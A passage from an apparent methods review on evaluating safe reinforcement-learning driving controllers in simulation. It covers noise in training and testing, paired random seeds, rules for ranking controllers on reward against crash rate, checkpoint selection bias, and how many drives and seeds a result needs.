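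Stolz and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately, without any random noise. Their simulated vehicle has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, and its shield requires it to keep at least its braking distance away from each one. For a vehicle of mass m, speed v and maximum braking force F, that distance is

mv²/(2F).

The shield assumes a mass of m = 1 and a braking force of F = 2, so at a speed of 2 it calculates a stopping distance of 1. If the brakes have worn to F = 1, the actual distance is 2. Stolz and colleagues varied the mass and the forces without updating the shield, and collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. When they gave the shield the correct values, the collisions disappeared in all the settings they tested, but the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

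If a simulator satisfies all of a shield's assumptions, a crash count of zero mostly shows that the programmers implemented the shield correctly. An evaluation should therefore include errors larger than the bound the shield assumes and cars that differ from its model.

### Training with noise, testing with noise

Noise during training can teach a controller to leave wider margins, while noise during testing measures how well it copes. Training one controller with noise and one without, then testing both under both conditions, gives four results:

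| | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | Performance in ideal conditions | Sensitivity to unfamiliar errors |
| Trained with noise | Price of the extra caution | Benefit of preparing for errors |

If a paper compares only the top-left and bottom-right results, readers can't tell whether a change came from different driving or from harder tests. Retraining at each noise level has this problem. *SafeExplorer* (2026) added noise to every action of a simulated running robot and retrained it at each noise level. Average falls rose from 164 without noise to 182 and then 388 as the noise increased. The noise may have tripped the robot directly, made running harder to learn, or both. The standard deviations across ten training runs (211, 267 and 329) are so large that the increase is uncertain.

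Rana and Malhi (2021), in *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, trained drivers in highway-env, some in ordinary traffic and others in traffic with randomly risky acceleration and steering. They then tested both kinds of driver in both kinds of traffic. Drivers trained in risky traffic earned more reward on all five tasks, and their advantage grew as the roads became busier.

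Rana and Malhi's measure of improvement combines the two kinds of test traffic, so a large gain in risky traffic could hide a loss in ordinary traffic. They also conclude that their drivers are better at avoiding collisions, but they compare rewards, which depend on speed as well as crashes. Publishing the crash rate for each of the four cases would have shown whether the drivers avoided collisions better in both kinds of traffic.

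Training with noise can indeed have a price. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tested learned controllers for traffic lights with different amounts of sensor noise. On one road network, the average travel times in seconds were:

| Noise level in the test | Trained without randomisation | Trained with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 157 | 167 |
| 5 | 163 | 165 |
| 10 | 179 | 169 |
| 20 | 227 | 184 |

The controller trained with randomisation gives longer travel times at the two lower noise levels and shorter ones at the two higher levels, so a test at a single level could have favoured either controller. On a second network, randomised training was better at every level reported, so the noise level at which it starts to help depends on the task. Driving controllers may behave similarly, but these figures measure travel times, not crashes.

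Training with noise also prepares a controller for only a limited range of noise. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a simulated electric car trained with observation noise of 0.02 followed its path equally well at test noise up to that level. Its tracking error rose sharply only above 0.05, which is worse than typical sensors according to the paper, so tests that stopped at 0.02 would have missed the rise.

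Randomised training can also make a controller less dependent on its safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a controller to balance a simulated pendulum, with a backup that takes over when necessary. After training with the normal mass, the controller triggered the backup 30% of the time when the pendulum was 30% lighter. After training with masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal, it no longer triggered the backup. Counting a shield's interventions could reveal the same effect in a driving experiment.

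### Giving every controller the same bad luck

If two controllers are tested with different random errors, one may crash less often because it had easier drives. Paired testing reduces this problem by giving both controllers the same random draws, including those for starting positions, sensor errors and the behaviour of other cars. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces this technique, known as common random numbers, to work from 1953.

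*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) treats each seed as one unit of the experiment. For driving, this means running both controllers with the same seed, subtracting one result from the other and averaging the differences over n seeds. *FlowCred* (2026), which uses the technique to train video generators, gives the variance of this average:

Var(paired) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB)/n.

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two controllers' results, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is positive if the same drives tend to be hard for both. With independent draws, the covariance term disappears:

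Var(independent) = (σ_A² + σ_B²)/n.

In the stopping example with σ = 2 m, a crash counts as 1 and a safe stop as 0. The variance is 0.213 for the controller that aims 1 metre short and 0.133 for the other. If the two are paired by giving them the same random errors, the first crashes whenever the second does, so their covariance is 0.110. After 100 stops each, the standard error of the difference in crash rates is 3.6 percentage points with pairing and 5.9 without. An unpaired test would need about 270 stops per controller for the same precision.

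Pairing can also make a comparison less precise. Suppose one controller drives near the left edge of the road and the other near the right. Gusts push the first off the road in 10% of drives and the second in a different 10%. The covariance is then −0.01, and pairing raises the variance from 0.18/n to 0.20/n. Such cases are probably unusual, because heavy traffic or poor sensor readings make driving harder for most controllers.

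The benefit of using the same random numbers in both drives usually fades as the drives diverge. If one controller brakes and the other changes lanes, they soon have different cars around them. In SafeDQN's traffic, the simulator picks a random vehicle ahead of the learner's car for an emergency stop. With the same random number, it may then stop a nearby car in one drive and a distant one in the other. The average difference is still correct, but the covariance between the two drives' results shrinks.

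The pairing can break much earlier if the program takes all its random numbers from a single sequence, as many do. If one controller's drive includes an extra vehicle that needs a random number, every later event gets a different number from its counterpart in the other drive. *Luck Is Not Skill* avoids this by giving each event a key that determines its random draw. In a driving simulator, the key could combine the seed, the vehicle, the time step and the type of error. The braking error of vehicle 12 at step 300 would then be the same in both drives, whatever happened before.

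Even with such keys, the same error can have different consequences, since a late brake by vehicle 12 affects only a car behind it. Pairing therefore helps most in short tests that begin from the same situation. For long drives, the experimenter can calculate the covariance from the results to see how much pairing still helps. Pairing test drives also does not reduce the variation between training seeds.

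## Deciding which controller is better

Often one controller crashes less and another earns more reward. To rank them, the experimenter needs a rule for weighing safety against reward. The ranking also depends on chance and on which saved version of each network the experimenter tests.

### A single score, a trade-off curve or a cost limit

In Schmidt and colleagues' roundabout results, which controller is better depends heavily on the rule used to compare them. All five learners trained on the same reward, which gives up to 1 point per step for speed, 100 points for arriving and −100 for a crash or a wrong turn. PPO and DQN are standard learners, RCPO+ is a Lagrangian method, and SafeDQN-Alt is SafeDQN with a different training objective.

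| Learner | Return | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 118 | 18% |
| SafeDQN-Alt | 97 | 0% |
| RCPO+ | 66 | 6% |
| SafeDQN | 44 | 0% |
| DQN | 42 | 4% |

A weighted sum subtracts a fixed penalty per crash from the reward. The return in the table already does this, with a penalty of 100 points per crash, and PPO ranks first. Adding another 117 points to the penalty (the 21-point gap in return divided by PPO's crash rate of 0.18) would make PPO and SafeDQN-Alt tie, and adding more would put SafeDQN-Alt first.

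A trade-off curve plots every controller's return against its crash rate. One controller dominates another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. SafeDQN-Alt dominates RCPO+, SafeDQN and DQN. That leaves PPO and SafeDQN-Alt, and neither dominates the other, so the curve doesn't show which of them is better.

Under a cost limit, the experimenter rejects every controller that exceeds it and ranks the rest by return. A limit of 5% rules out PPO and RCPO+, and SafeDQN-Alt ranks first among the remaining controllers.

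The weighted sum always produces a complete ranking and makes the penalty for safety violations explicit, but that penalty is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner becomes unsafe, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing.

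*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that swings up to 2.5 metres from the lane centre, although the vehicle was allowed to stray only 1.8 metres. With the smaller penalty, it stayed within the safety limits in 1.8% of test episodes. With the larger one, it did so in all of them, but its typical distance from the path rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. It still learned to follow the path to some extent, since driving straight would have put it about 1.77 metres off. For a simulated drone, the same two penalties gave 47.3% and 99.9% safe episodes, so the effect of a given penalty varies with the task.

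This objection applies to penalties used in training, not to weights used to score finished controllers. But a weighted sum can also rule out a controller that no other controller dominates. Take controllers A and B from the discussion of crash penalties, with average returns before penalties of 100 and 90 and crash rates of 10% and 2%, and add a controller C with a return of 93 and a crash rate of 6%. None of the three dominates another. C beats A only if each crash deducts more than 175 points, and beats B only if each crash deducts fewer than 75, so C can't win under any weight. Yet C is the best choice for anyone who can accept a crash rate of up to 7%.

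A trade-off curve would show C, and it does not require choosing a single penalty or limit. However, it often leaves several controllers unranked, and each added measure makes it rarer for one controller to dominate another. A fair curve also takes a lot of training, because each method must be trained at several penalties or limits. A single setting gives only one point, and another setting of the same method might have outperformed the other method.

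Ray and colleagues prefer a limit because engineering standards usually state safety requirements that way. They also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which improving the safety measure further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This argument is convincing for following distance, where 80 metres may be no safer in practice than 70, but less convincing for crashes, because each crash avoided is a gain.

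A limit also turns a small difference in crash rate into a pass or a fail. With a limit of 5%, a controller that crashes in 4.9% of drives passes and one that crashes in 5.1% fails, however much more reward the second earns. A test of 100 drives can't tell the two apart, since a measured rate near 5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If no controller meets the limit, the rule produces no ranking. A parked car meets almost any limit, so a limit needs a minimum completion rate alongside it.

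Ray and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that a mistake in the cost formula can make a controller unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. They reply that a learner could acquire the cost formula from human judgements, as some already do with rewards. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the machine is doing.

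For driving, a limit works well if it comes from outside the experiment, such as from the crash rate of a controller already in service. If the experimenters have to invent the limit, they can unintentionally favour their own method. In that case, a plot of all the controllers, with the break-even penalty for each remaining pair, is better.

### How Safety Gym ranks learners

The practice of applying a cost limit before comparing rewards comes largely from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced. A robot, which can be a simple point, a small car or a four-legged walker, has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas and objects. In the 18 tasks with safety requirements, the layout changes at random every episode, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost.

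Ray and colleagues record each learner's average return, average cost per episode, and cost rate (the average cost per training step). They rank every learner whose average cost per episode exceeds the limit below every learner that meets it. Among learners that meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks above another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Safety Gym's method can therefore also leave two such learners unranked, if one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

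This happened in their own results. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three seeds per task, as a proportion of PPO's result. PPO ignored costs. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit. CPO is a constrained method that recalculates its penalty at every update, and TRPO is an earlier algorithm related to PPO. The last two columns are weighted sums calculated from the published figures.

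| Learner | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate | Return − ½ × excess | Return − excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

If an excess cost equal to 2 or 3% of PPO's is treated as noise, the two Lagrangian learners meet the limit and the others exceed it. Of those two, TRPO with the Lagrangian method has the higher return, but PPO with the Lagrangian method has the lower cost rate, so neither ranks above the other. The weighted sums give complete rankings, but doubling the weight on excess cost moves TRPO from first to last.

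Ray and colleagues call their use of the cost rate potentially controversial. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, whereas the budget-based measures discussed earlier count only the excess over the limit. But a steady learner and one that swings between harmless and dangerous behavior can have the same rate, and a dangerous start can have little effect on the rate over a very long run.

Ray and colleagues include the cost rate because they expect some training to move into the real world. For a driving controller that trains only in simulation, the crash rate in test drives can replace the cost rate.

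### Comparing safety at equal return

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, compare the safety of two methods when both perform equally well, so they don't have to choose a safety penalty or limit. They tested this in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. After every 100 training episodes, they recorded the return and the largest angle the pole reached. They then grouped these records by return and compared the methods' average largest angle within each group.

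Lim and colleagues' own method had smaller angles than its rivals in most bins, and the smallest at a return of 500, the maximum. But in two of the six settings, it was so cautious that its returns stayed low. Another method, CQL, also had small angles in some settings but performed poorly overall. The comparison by bins can't show overall performance, so Lim and colleagues also show the learning curves.

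CartPole only partly suits this comparison because its return and safety are almost the same thing. The cart earns a point for each step until the pole tips too far, so most low returns come from episodes in which the pole fell. Driving separates return from safety more clearly, but if the return includes a crash penalty, the method that crashes more must have driven better in other respects to land in the same bin. Sorting by distance or by return before penalties avoids this problem.

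Lim and colleagues sort stages of training into bins by return. Sorting single drives this way would be a mistake because a crash usually ends the drive and cuts off later reward. The high-return bins would then contain few crashes for any controller.

Even a careful comparison of crash rates at equal return can favour the worse method. Suppose method A crashes in 4% of drives at a return of about 50 and never reaches a higher return. Method B crashes in 6% of drives when its return is 50, but later reaches 90 with a crash rate of 3%. A is safer in the only return bin they share, yet B's finished controller is safer and better at driving. The comparison shows whether a method is safer only because it does less, so it can usefully supplement a comparison of finished controllers but can't replace it.

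### Which checkpoint to report

During training, programs save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Checkpoints can drive very differently from one another, and the experimenter has to decide which one represents the method.

Schmidt and colleagues tested each checkpoint for 100 episodes and discarded those with a crash rate above the 10th percentile of their training run, which leaves roughly the safest tenth. From the remaining checkpoints in each run, they selected the one with the highest return, then averaged the returns and crash rates of the selected checkpoints over four runs. They did this instead of using the last checkpoint because the performance of learners like theirs tends to drop at some point in training. All the figures in the roundabout table come from this procedure.

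The filter makes crash rates look lower than they are, because a checkpoint can pass by luck. Suppose a learner has 40 checkpoints, each with a true crash rate of 3%. (The paper gives the interval between tests as 50 million steps, but training lasted only 2 million. If the intended figure was 50,000, there were 40 checkpoints.) In 100 episodes, each checkpoint has a 5% chance of no crashes and a 15% chance of exactly one. About eight of the 40 will have at most one crash, and the filter will usually keep only those. Their measured crash rate averages about 0.8%, roughly a quarter of the true rate.

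Schmidt and colleagues describe only one set of test episodes per checkpoint, so their crash rates probably have this bias. They treated all the learners alike, which makes the comparison fairer, but the filter still favors learners with erratic checkpoints over steady ones. The filter also sets no absolute standard, and on one of the highway tasks the reported checkpoints of SafeDQN-Alt crashed in 38% of episodes.

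Picking the highest return has a similar effect and can reverse a ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from programs that learn to play Atari video games. A method called CURL ranked above one called DER in the published scores, but CURL's evaluation had used a maximum over several results. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

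Yun and colleagues used separate episodes to select controllers and to test them. They trained each method with ten seeds and selected one checkpoint per seed using periodic tests of ten episodes. They then tested each selected checkpoint for 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 per method. A dangerous checkpoint could get through a ten-episode test by luck, but one that crashes in 5% of drives would crash about 50 times in the 1,000-episode test. They don't describe the selection criterion, which matters because choosing by reward and choosing by safety can lead to different controllers.

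The selection episodes and the test episodes should also use different random draws, and preferably different roads. The simplest alternative is to report the last checkpoint, which needs no selection episodes but can be unfair to a method whose performance happens to dip at the end of training.

### How many test drives are enough

A controller that completes n independent drives without a crash may still have a crash rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give such a result 5% of the time is the solution of

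(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about p = 3/n.

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For small n, the exact solution is slightly lower than 3/n.

| Drives without a crash | Highest plausible crash rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

SafeDreamer's ten successful drives out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. A crash rate of 0% in 100 episodes doesn't show that a controller is safer than one that crashed once.

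The same calculation shows how far simulated tests are from demonstrating safety on real roads. In the United States, traffic kills roughly one person per 160 million kilometres (100 million miles). A car would have to drive about 480 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that. Driving non-stop at 50 km/h, one car would need about 1,100 years. The 300 test drives in Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill's overtaking experiment covered about 100 simulated kilometres. Minor collisions are far more common than fatal ones, so measuring their rate takes much less driving, but a low rate of minor collisions doesn't prove a low rate of fatal ones.

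When both controllers crash, the experimenter has to compare two uncertain rates. At the intersection in the tests of H-CtRL, the slow controller crashed in 7 of 100 drives and H-CtRL in 10. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.07 × 0.93/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) = 0.039,

so the difference of 0.03 is only 0.76 standard errors. A 95% interval for it runs from about −5 to +11 percentage points, which includes the possibility that H-CtRL is the safer of the two.

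The number of drives needed per controller is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true crash rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| True crash rates | Drives per controller |
|---|---|
| 10% and 36% | about 40 |
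| 7% and 10% | about 1,350 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The rates in the first row are those of H-CtRL and random switching, so 100 drives were plenty for that comparison. With good controllers, as in the last row, showing that one is twice as safe as the other takes tens of thousands of drives. Giving both controllers the same random events or measuring something more frequent than crashes can reduce that number.

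### Why more drives don't replace more seeds

These formulas apply to a particular trained network. A paper that recommends a training method makes a broader claim, because anyone who uses the method will get a different network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result from a single seed an anecdote. It lists several reasons why networks trained by the same method differ, including their random starting values, exploration and the order in which the program reuses stored experience.

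Suppose a method's networks have an average crash rate of 8%, and the rates of individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of τ = 4 percentage points. With S seeds and n test drives for each, the variance of the measured average is

τ²/S + σ²/(Sn),

where σ² is the variance between drives of the same network, here about 0.072. One network tested for 10,000 drives gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, almost all of it from the first term, which more drives can't reduce. Ten networks tested for 100 drives each give a standard error of 1.5 points with a tenth of the driving.

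In Yun and colleagues' vehicle experiment, one learner's results varied greatly between seeds. SAC-Lagrangian, trained with a cost limit of zero, was safe in 30% of its 10,000 test episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be 29% to 31%. But the networks trained from its ten seeds differed so much that the interval calculated across seeds is 0% to 67%. For a rival method with a safeguard, the seeds agreed closely, and the same calculation gives 97.5% to 98.2%. A reader who knows only the total number of episodes can't tell how much the seeds varied.

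If a company has already chosen one network and will never retrain it, other seeds are irrelevant and the company needs more test drives. Those drives measure how safe that network is, but they are little help in predicting how safe the next one will be.

Crash counts from training need even more care, because the crashes in a training run are not independent. A crash can lead the network to avoid similar situations, which prevents later crashes, or to drive in a way that causes more. The experimenter therefore can't treat 300 training crashes as 300 independent pieces of evidence. Each training run provides one count, and the spread between runs shows how reliable the average is.

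Stachowicz and Levine's rollover counts show that one method can be far less predictable than another on the same task. On bumpy ground, the standard algorithm averaged 363 rollovers with a standard deviation of 56 between runs. That is three times the standard deviation of about 19 (the square root of 363) expected if rollovers happened independently at a constant rate. Their own method averaged 100 rollovers with a standard deviation of 9, close to the 10 expected under the same assumption. Five runs of each method were still enough here, because the difference between the two averages is about ten standard errors.

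### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues report that researchers in the field usually do 3 to 10 training runs, mainly because more would take too much computing time. To find out how misleading such small samples are, they ran five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. They found that comparing median scores requires closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many consider sufficient.

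Agarwal and colleagues' main alternative is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose eight seeds have crash rates of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 34%. The mean is 6%, which describes none of the networks well. The interquartile mean is the average of 2, 2, 2 and 3, or 2.25%. One extreme result can't distort it, and in their tests it varied much less between samples than the median.

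This makes the interquartile mean a good summary of reward but a risky one for crashes. The network that crashed in 34% of drives may be the most important finding in the experiment, and the interquartile mean discards it. In Yun and colleagues' drone task, the learner with the large penalty was safe in 99.9% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was 100%. Yun and colleagues also report the share of all episodes that were safe and the result of the worst seed, so readers are not misled. A comparison of crash rates should include both the overall rate and the worst seed's result.

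A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change with other seeds. With ten results, for example, a program draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If the experiment covers several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues draw separately within each task, so that every task keeps its share of the results. For driving tests, the program should draw whole seeds with all their episodes. Drawing single episodes from one large pool treats them as independent and produces the same falsely narrow interval as before.

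The bootstrap doesn't assume that results follow a normal distribution, and crash rates near zero don't follow one. But Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with only three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t interval. It advises researchers to check the distribution of their results and use the t interval where its assumptions hold.

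The bootstrap fails when no seed has had a crash, because every draw then contains only zeros and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yun and colleagues report such intervals for their own method, from 100% to 100% safe. If 10,000 safe episodes are treated as independent drives, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If all ten networks tested are safe, up to 26% of the networks that the method produces could still be unsafe. Yun and colleagues also prove safety mathematically, which is much stronger evidence than the interval if the proof's assumptions hold.

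Comparing many methods also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a paper compares its method with eleven equally good rivals and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 43%, assuming the comparisons are independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adjusting for this. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the eleven would be tested at about 0.45%.

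Agarwal and colleagues advise against reducing such results to "significant" or "not significant". A difference of 3 percentage points with an interval from −5 to +11 means the test was too small to tell whether the two controllers are equally safe.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares driving controllers should give:

- the ranking rule, including any price per crash, cost limit or minimum completion rate, and whether the experimenters chose it before seeing the results;
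- the crashes, kilometres driven, completed drives and return before penalties for every seed, including the worst;
- the rule for choosing checkpoints, with test results from episodes that played no part in the choice;
- the number of training seeds and of test drives per seed, with intervals that treat each seed as one result;
- an upper bound wherever the crash count is zero;
- an interval for the difference between controllers, adjusted if there are many comparisons;
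- training-time counts, if they matter for the intended use, as one total per run.
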